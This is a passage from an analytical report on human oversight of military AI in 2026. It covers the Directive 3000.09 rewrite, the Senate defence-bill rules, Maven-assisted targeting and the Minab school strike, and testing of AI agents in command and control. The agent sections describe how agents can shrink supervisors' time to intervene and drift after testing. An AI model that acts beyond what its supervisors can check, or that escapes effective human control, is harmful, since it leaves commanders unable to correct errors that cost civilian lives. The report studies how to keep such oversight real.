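Tests must likewise use realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as possible causes of failure, so testing only the computer would be incomplete. It states that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

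These duties are sensible, but most lack numerical standards. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum number of weapons per supervisor and no share of wrongful launches that a crew must be able to stop. It leaves thresholds for risk and reliability to later work that an under secretary oversees. A service could therefore train its operators, certify them and give them a clear display without measuring whether their veto prevents mistakes.

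### The rewrite of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June about the dangers of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

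In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions instead of replacing them. The 2023 text leaves room for such disagreement. Suppose software finds 40 vehicles, ranks them as targets and offers a button marked "accept all". Even an operator who presses it without looking at any of the vehicles has arguably selected the targets, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review.

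The definition of a target group has a similar gap. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not all tanks of a given model. An order to attack every tank in one valley on one afternoon falls between the two. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover planning software that produces a list of targets. Yet a person approving strikes from that list could depend on the software as heavily as a Patriot crew depends on its screen.

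AI companies' own limits on military use also caused conflict. After Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive action. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional, but an appeals court upheld another in September.

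### The Senate panel's rules

Congress could put the requirement for human judgment into law, so that the Pentagon could not change it alone. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a draft of the annual defence bill that would do this (Breaking Defense, 2026). The draft would bar the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). It would also prohibit using the technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

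The draft is more specific than the directive about what a supervisor needs. As Liang describes it, the draft would require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Systems would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The committee took much of its text from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). In Kelly's bill, "ultimate human responsibility" means a person's ability to understand, supervise and intervene in the weapon's operation, according to the summary in Quiver Quantitative's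 *S. 4682*.

Two provisions of the draft would produce evidence that researchers have lacked. One would require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Patriot's near misses in 1991 are known mainly from anecdotes. The other would require the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects soldiers' ability to keep essential skills, which was Bainbridge's concern in 1983. The draft gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

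The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, while Hegseth has proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The House version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon, which would update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account. It goes further than the 2023 directive on one point, by requiring the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including software for developing targets, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported. The guidelines would cover the planning software that may now fall outside the rules.

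By mid-October, the House had passed its bill, while the Senate's text was still the committee's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such rules in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Congress had not enacted a final bill by early December, so the committee's rules remained a proposal.

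### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. The early talks centred on the phrase "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons. Most parties supported the idea but did not agree on a definition, and the United States objected that the phrase was subjective and ambiguous.

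The experts' group that conducts the talks now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human Command*). It combines the American term with the campaigners', and "context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary. By spring 2026, the talks had not produced a binding treaty. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic wrote in 2023 that ten countries investing heavily in the technology had consistently resisted negotiating one, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom. Positions can also be hard to interpret. China publicly supported a ban in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues consider its criteria for a banned weapon technologically and logically implausible.

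### Ten seconds and one display

One case shows how much the competing standards differ. In the imaginary battery, the computer has labelled an aircraft hostile and will fire in ten seconds unless the supervisor presses the veto button. The supervisor's only display shows the aircraft's track and the label. If it takes three seconds to notice and read the alert, four to send another identification query and one to press the button, two seconds remain. A call to the neighbouring unit takes 20 seconds, so the query is the only outside check there is time for, and it cannot help if the aircraft's transponder is broken, as the Tornado's was.

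This arrangement could well pass under Directive 3000.09, because the supervisor can stop the launch before any damage occurs and a commander chose to switch on the veto mode. The best argument for such a flexible standard is that no fixed number of seconds would suit both a ballistic missile and a lone aircraft. The standard's weakness is that "appropriate" can describe almost any arrangement. An official who wanted to reject this one would have a better case under the interface clause, which is meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", because a track and a label provide little information.

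The Senate panel's rules would give that official more requirements to apply. The battery has a supervisor and a veto, but a reviewer could find that one display does not provide adequate monitoring data. A label without reasons looks even less adequate if the operator must also understand the weapon's behaviour, as in Kelly's bill. However, none of the requirements Liang lists is a minimum time, so a second display would meet the requirement for data even if nobody could read it in ten seconds. The records of target selection would be more useful after a mistaken launch, when investigators could use them to reconstruct why the computer chose the aircraft.

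#### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the hardest standard for this supervisor to meet. Liu and Xu require that people understand how the system reaches its decisions, that they can correct it effectively, and that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to someone. They also cite a definition in which people make "informed choices within adequate timeframes". The supervisor can press a button but has little basis for an informed choice, and has time only to accept the label or guess. For high-risk uses such as autonomous weapons, Liu and Xu would limit AI to supporting a human decision. The veto mode would fail that requirement however long the countdown lasted, because the battery can fire without the operator deciding to fire.

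The best argument for this standard is that it blames people only for mistakes they were able to prevent. If the battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, an inquiry might ask why the supervisor did not press the button. It would be unfair to blame a supervisor who had no realistic chance of detecting the mistake, and punishing them would not make the next launch safer. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a theoretical basis in 2018. On their account, whatever produces the action must respond to reasons for and against it. A friendly flight plan is a strong reason not to fire, but the battery cannot respond to it if the plan reaches neither the computer nor the display.

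Their theory does not require one person to control the weapon directly at every moment. Designers and commanders could supply some of the control, for example by programming the computer to check flight plans. This helps answer the main objection to the standard, that a strict demand for informed human choice would rule out the only effective defence against some missiles. But it also makes the standard harder to apply, because people who disagree about the supervisor can now also disagree about everyone else involved.

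#### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues proposed meaningful human command in April 2026 because they think control is the wrong model for capable machines. In their view, meaningful human control assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. They base their proposal on mission command, which many Western forces have adopted from nineteenth-century Prussian practice. A commander states the operation's purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk. Subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome, and the commander remains responsible without watching every action.

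On this standard, the commander's earlier decisions matter more than the ten-second veto. The commander might have limited the automatic mode to one sector, closed that sector to friendly aircraft and specified that the battery should fire only at objects flying faster than any aircraft the coalition has there. Those decisions could take hours and draw on the whole staff's knowledge. If the commander made them well, the battery could be under meaningful command even with a supervisor who can do almost nothing in the last ten seconds. A veto would not make up for switching the mode on without setting such limits. The proposal's strongest point is that it places human judgment at a stage when people have time to use it.

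The comparison with a human subordinate is less convincing. Mission command depends on shared understanding and on trust in a subordinate's competence at the task. A lieutenant who knows that the aim is to protect the airfield can see that an aircraft with its landing lights on does not fit the order to shoot, but a classifier not built to consider landing lights will not make that connection. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Commanders also cannot foresee everything, and nobody had told the Patriot crews to expect a descending Tornado with a silent transponder. In such a case, the last person watching may still be the only one who can notice the problem.

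#### What the loop leaves out

In May 2026, Wilson, Swana and colleagues argued in *Humanwashing* that describing a human as "in" or "on" the loop reassures people without telling them what the human can do. The word "loop" made sense for Sheridan's remote-controlled machines, where information flowed from sensors to a person and instructions flowed back. In everyday use, however, a colleague who is kept in the loop receives information but need not act on it. Wilson and colleagues think writers shift from one meaning to the other, so that a person who merely receives information seems to have control.

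They would ask who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. The battery's supervisor sees a track and a label and has ten seconds to intervene, and nobody knows whether intervening has any meaningful effect. "On the loop" conveys none of this, though it does usefully indicate that the battery will fire if the supervisor does nothing. The criticism also applies less well to air defence than to the office and medical software that the paper is mostly about, because a battery with a radar, a launcher and an operator really is a control loop.

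Their point about incentives applies more directly to weapons. Some European data-protection rights cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a person to the process. Directive 3000.09 creates a similar incentive. A defensive weapon can be exempt from senior review only if a person supervises it. A developer therefore benefits from including a veto button, even if it rarely prevents a mistake.

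Whether a human veto prevents mistakes has to be measured. Suppose a computer is about to fire at 100 objects, of which 95 are enemy missiles and five are friendly aircraft, and a supervisor on the loop can veto each launch. With ten seconds and one display, the supervisor saves one aircraft but mistakenly lets two missiles through, so the veto may do more harm than good. Another supervisor with the same veto, but with a minute and a display of friendly flight plans, saves four aircraft and also lets two missiles through.

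Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies that makes the first result plausible. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was more accurate than the people. The studies did not involve firing missiles, so they cannot be used to calculate a figure for a Patriot crew. Exercises with simulated errors could provide one, but none of the standards, from Directive 3000.09 to meaningful human command, sets a figure the crew would have to reach.

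## AI targeting and AI agents, 2017 to December 2026

The operator of the imaginary air-defence battery has to decide whether an approaching object is hostile, mostly from what the radar and identification equipment show in the next few seconds. Since 2017, the US armed forces have also built software that looks for possible targets, ranks them and helps to plan the strikes. Someone approving a strike on a building needs to know what people use it for, who is inside, how old the information is, and whether the military gain justifies the harm, and sensor readings alone rarely answer these questions.

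The time pressure also has a different source. A crew facing a ballistic missile has only seconds because the missile is fast. A building does not move, so the time for reviewing a strike on it depends largely on the pace commanders choose. A mobile missile launcher falls between the two because it can fire and drive away.

### From labelling video to planning strikes

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software label objects in drone video, which analysts had been doing by eye. By October 2022 it was dividing up the project, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. The Maven Smart System, a wider platform built by Palantir, grew out of this work. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to bring the platform to thousands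 of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations.

A senior Pentagon research official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a status that secures long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October, according to Vincent (2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

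Maven now supports most of the steps from a sensor reading to a strike. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find possible targets, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials describe using it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program. Maven then routes the target through the chain of command for approval, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. The table's last column shows what a person still has to judge at each step.

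| Step | What the software does | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines sensor data and intelligence reports | Whether the data are current |
| Identify | Marks possible targets | Whether the object is what the label says |
| Rank | Puts the most important targets first | Whether the order fits the commander's aims |
| Plan | Helps match a weapon to the target | Whether the weapon would harm people nearby |
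| Approve | Passes the proposal up the chain of command | Whether to strike |

On Sheridan's scale, this arrangement is at level 4 or 5, because the computer recommends and a person must approve. The commander at the last step sees a target that software and staff have already labelled, ranked and matched with a weapon. If the error is in the first row, the commander can find it only by checking the original data or asking someone who has checked it.

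Putting everything in one program can make supervision harder. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Staff no longer have to copy information between those systems, which saves time and prevents copying errors. But merging the data can also hide conflicts, such as two different records of the same building, that might have led someone to ask why they differed.

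Little public evidence exists on how often Maven is wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are too old to describe the software of late 2026. They also don't measure how often proposed targets are wrong, because staff may discard a bad label before anyone proposes a strike.

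### The case for speed

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The American air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping the armed forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

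In September, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he expected the advantage to go to whichever side can see, understand, decide and act first (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). He pointed to Ukraine, where cheap drones use computer vision to keep flying towards a target after losing their radio link. An army that takes hours to plan a strike could lose many soldiers to an enemy that takes minutes.

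The argument is strongest for targets that move. Suppose a launcher stays in place for 40 minutes after firing and a weapon takes 15 minutes to reach it. If staff need two hours to plan the strike, they will miss it. If software cuts the planning to five minutes, they can hit the launcher and still have 20 minutes to check that it is a launcher. Automation can therefore lengthen the time for review as well as shorten it. Semafor reports that Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. Commanders can use the time saved to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets.

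The Pentagon's public figures measure how many targets it attacked. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, yet the war was still going on in November. Feldstein's objection is mainly about strategy, but it also matters for supervision, because if commanders gain little from striking a fixed target today instead of tomorrow, they have little reason to hurry the person checking it.

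In current American concepts, AI may help detect, identify or prioritise targets, while a person keeps authority over the final decision, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Under US targeting doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects, according to The Decoder. The military's account establishes who is responsible, but judging how well the review works would also require knowing how long reviewers spend on each proposal, how many they reject and how many of their decisions turn out to be wrong.

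### Thirty seconds for each proposal

The time available for a review follows from the number of proposals and the number of reviewers:

seconds per proposal = 3,600 × reviewers ÷ proposals per hour

If software produces 120 proposals an hour, one person reviewing them all without breaks has 30 seconds for each. The times in this table are invented, but they give a rough idea of what a reviewer can do in that time.

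| Check | Time needed | Possible in 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the target's label and location | 8 seconds | Yes |
| Look at the latest image on file | 7 seconds | Yes |
| Read the date of the intelligence record | 5 seconds | Yes |
| See whether the software has flagged a protected site | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Record a decision | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Compare images from several years | 5 minutes | No |
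| Ask the analyst who wrote the record | 15 minutes | No |
| Obtain and study a new image | Hours | No |

The first five steps take exactly 30 seconds. They let the reviewer catch a proposal that contradicts itself, such as the label "missile store" on a picture of an empty field. They are much less useful when the label, the record and the image on file agree but the building's use has since changed. The reviewer also has no time to estimate how many civilians are nearby, so has to accept whatever figure the software or staff provide.

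Longer reviews require more people. If each proposal takes 20 minutes, one person can review three an hour, and 120 an hour would take 40 reviewers. A commander could reduce staff by fully reviewing only doubtful cases. If software flags 12 of the 120 for 20 minutes each, and the other 108 get 30 seconds, the work takes about five reviewers. This only helps if the software flags the bad proposals, since a wrong target with a tidy record and a high confidence score would get only 30 seconds of review.

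Volumes vary in practice. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour, although identifying an asset is not the same as proposing to attack it. The 13,000 targets of Epic Fury averaged about 14 an hour. At 20 minutes per target, five reviewers on duty at all times could have reviewed them all, though the first day's 1,000 targets would have required 14 reviewers.

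These totals leave out rejected proposals, and staff may have prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. Even so, if reviewers had examined ten proposals for every target struck, an average of about 50 reviewers would have been on duty. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the targeting systems may be unable to keep up. An armed force with more than 100,000 Maven users should be able to find 50 reviewers, so a general shortage of people is a poor excuse for 30-second reviews. The force might still lack reviewers with the right expertise.

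Final approval is harder to spread among many people. A single commander who approved 1,000 strikes in 24 hours without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each. The commander can rely on the reviewers' work, but then the reviewers are the safeguard, and the final approval adds little unless the commander knows which cases they doubted.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, the highest being at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

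In March, an unnamed US official said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun (Michigan Public, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, public records and interviews, and reported that at least one American missile had struck the school in Iran. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but it had still not done so by 26 November.

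News reports give a fairly consistent account of the underlying error. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the site had changed, but the military's intelligence record did not reflect this. Semafor reports that public information showed a school on the base, and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. A specialist comparing old and new pictures might have noticed these changes, but it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison.

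Two reports suggest that someone could have caught the error. The Decoder, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that an analyst's note identifying the site as a school was missed during targeting. According to Σγούρδου (2026) in the Greek edition of HuffPost, CNN reported in July that personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the database.

AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role, citing the investigation.

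| Statement | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A strike hit the school on 28 February and killed more than 150 people | Established, though the counts differ |
| An American missile hit the school | Well supported by the preliminary assessment and independent reporting, but not formally accepted by the US government |
| The intelligence record was out of date | Reported by several outlets; official findings unpublished |
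| Staff missed a note or ignored warnings | Reported by news organisations; official findings unpublished |
| Maven recommended the site | Reported by Bloomberg; official findings unpublished |
| AI caused the strike | Unproven |

Even if Maven recommended the site, it may not have caused the mistake. If the record listed the school as part of a base, planners using paper files could have chosen it too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. If so, automation might have contributed by placing an old error on a longer list of targets, leaving reviewers less time to check it. The investigation should be able to establish whether this happened at Minab by finding out how long reviewers had and what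 they saw.

If the software and the reviewers both relied on the old record, a reviewer could follow every step in the 30-second check, find nothing inconsistent and approve the strike. A reviewer who had no better information would not be showing automation bias. If the reports that staff ignored warnings are accurate, those staff might have been showing it. But if the database attached the same warning to thousands of records, they may have learned to disregard it, as people do with frequent false alarms.

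After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a secondary report. There is a good case for such checks. Some targeting experts hope software could compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person, The Decoder reports. If such a check had flagged 5 percent of 13,000 targets, and each flag took an analyst 20 minutes, the reviews would have taken under six hours a day over the 38 days. The comparison has to use a source that does not copy the military's database, or it will repeat that database's errors.

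The Pentagon had meanwhile reduced the staff who could supply outside information about civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that a programme begun in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, but that the administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Their judgement covers many operations and does not show that a larger team would have found the school.

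### The hearing of 16 September

The House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up the problem of review time at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). In the hearing notice, the commission covered decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons, and raised the concern that human control over life-and-death decisions was eroding. The five witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but no one representing the Pentagon.

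Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Mysyshyn doubted a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. The person might lack the information, time or ability to challenge it. Mysyshyn gave Ukraine as an example of AI shortening decisions from hours to minutes.

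Each of these shortages has a different remedy. More reviewers or fewer proposals would allow more time for each review, and an independent source would supply the missing information. The ability to challenge a recommendation depends partly on rank and custom. A junior analyst who rejects one proposal in ten may be doing excellent work, but a commander who counts targets struck may think the analyst is slowing down the war.

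The witnesses offered arguments about how reviewers performed in Iran, but no measurements. Some evidence from elsewhere comes from reporting, cited by Just Security, that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, often treated its recommendations as though people had made them. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned in June that the standard of civilian protection could decline gradually as governments accept less human judgment. Such a decline might go unnoticed because each approval would still carry a person's name.

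### Agents that make plans

Maven mostly helps staff with steps they already performed, whereas AI agents can choose the steps themselves. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing test methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented practices and found that these rested on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for AI agents. They sorted the assumptions into four groups: that testers can specify what a system will do, that it will stay the same after the test, that parts tested separately will work together as expected,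 and that people can supervise it.

Suppose a commander asks for a plan to stop an enemy convoy. One AI agent predicts the convoy's route, and from that route a second chooses where to attack. A third assigns drones and a fourth schedules their refuelling. If the first agent picks the wrong road, the others may still produce a consistent plan for an attack there. The supervisor sees a map, a timetable and a list of drones that match because they all depend on the same mistake.

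Errors also accumulate along such a chain. If each step in a 20-step plan is right 98 percent of the time, about 67 percent of plans will be sound. This assumes that errors are independent and that any error spoils the result. A good agent may correct its own mistakes, so the true figure could be much higher. Testing each step separately would not reveal that figure, which is why Richard and colleagues want testers to examine the agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer.

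#### Shorter windows and more to supervise

Richard and colleagues expect agents to leave supervisors less time to intervene, because activity speeds up when agents delegate to one another, and failures affect the operation sooner. If four staff officers each spend 15 minutes on the convoy plan, someone has an hour to notice the wrong road before the plan is complete. Four agents taking 30 seconds each would leave two minutes, though the supervisor could still reject the finished plan before anyone acted on it.

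They also expect a heavier supervisory load. If each agent submits three plans an hour, a supervisor has five minutes for each plan with four agents, but only one minute with 20. The fan-out equation has the same weakness here as with drones, because an agent that has not detected its own error does not request help.

An agent that retains information from earlier work may behave differently a month later even if nobody has changed its program. It may also select new sources or add other agents after testing ends. A supervisor who learned in training that the agent was right 95 percent of the time may trust it just as much after its accuracy falls to 85 percent. In line with Muir's account of trust, Richard and colleagues point out that people can calibrate their reliance only against a known standard of performance.

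#### Testing the supervisor and the software together

Richard and colleagues conclude that an operator's presence is not enough to establish human oversight. They identify supervision as a problem but do not assess methods for testing it, because that would require experiments with people, which were outside their review. They leave this assessment as a priority for later research.

The software that performs best alone may not perform best with a supervisor, as with the alarms that Sorkin and Woods studied in 1985. In this invented comparison, supervisors review plans from two systems.

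| System | Plans that are wrong | Wrong plans that supervisors catch | Wrong plans that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, more accurate but hard to check | 5 percent | 20 percent | 4 percent |
| B, less accurate but easy to check | 10 percent | 70 percent | 3 percent |

System A would score better in a test of the software alone, but System B lets fewer mistakes through when a supervisor reviews the plans. A fair test would also measure how many good plans supervisors rejected and how long they took, and it would be repeated with more agents per supervisor. System B might lose its advantage when a supervisor has one minute for each plan instead of five.

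Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrow claims about the software itself. Testers might show that an agent works within a defined mission, or that its results vary by no more than a stated amount from one run to the next. Separate software could enforce a fixed limit, for example by blocking any target whose record is more than 90 days old. This block would work even when the supervisor is busy, though it depends on the date in the record being right. Richard and colleagues also recommend continued monitoring in service and an expiry date for test results.

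Their paper analyses published methods and draws on interviews with experts. It does not measure how supervisors perform with agents, so the shorter windows and heavier loads are predictions, though plausible ones given the earlier experiments with drones. Agents might reduce the load by checking each other's work, but only if the checking agent relies on different sources from the agent it checks.

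### Supervisors in the new doctrine

American policy in 2026 has focused on adopting AI faster. According to Oliverio, the Pentagon's January AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military processes around current AI capabilities. This redesign offers a chance to plan the supervisor's job from the start, instead of leaving people only the tasks the software cannot do.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, and it will affect supervisors mainly through the new text. Until the Pentagon publishes that text, the 2023 version still applies. It requires training but doesn't limit how many weapons one person can supervise, and it may not cover people who only review Maven's proposals.

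On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of robotic and autonomous systems. It would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would set up its own command to work under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the combatant command requires legislation.

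The command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes, is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should lose more money than the United States. That aim favours large numbers of cheap machines, and their supervisors are part of the cost. If 6,000 drones fly at once and one person can supervise six, the force needs 1,000 supervisors on duty, or 3,000 for three shifts. If planners assume that each person can supervise 20, the force needs only 900 for three shifts. If people can supervise 20 drones in exercises but only six in battle, the force would have less than a third of the supervisors it needed and no quick way to train the rest.

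A one-page memo dated 30 November, which Vincent reported on 2 December, set the command's first deadlines. The Pentagon was to send implementation guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. It was to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command was to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

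The career fields are the milestone that matters most for supervisors. Patriot crews often moved to other jobs before they became expert, and a separate career in robotics could keep people in the work for longer. Much depends on what the services teach them, because someone trained mainly to launch and repair drones might not be able to recognise a bad target or a flawed plan. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a training standard or a number of supervisors, but both are more likely to appear in the guidance to the services than in a one-page schedule.
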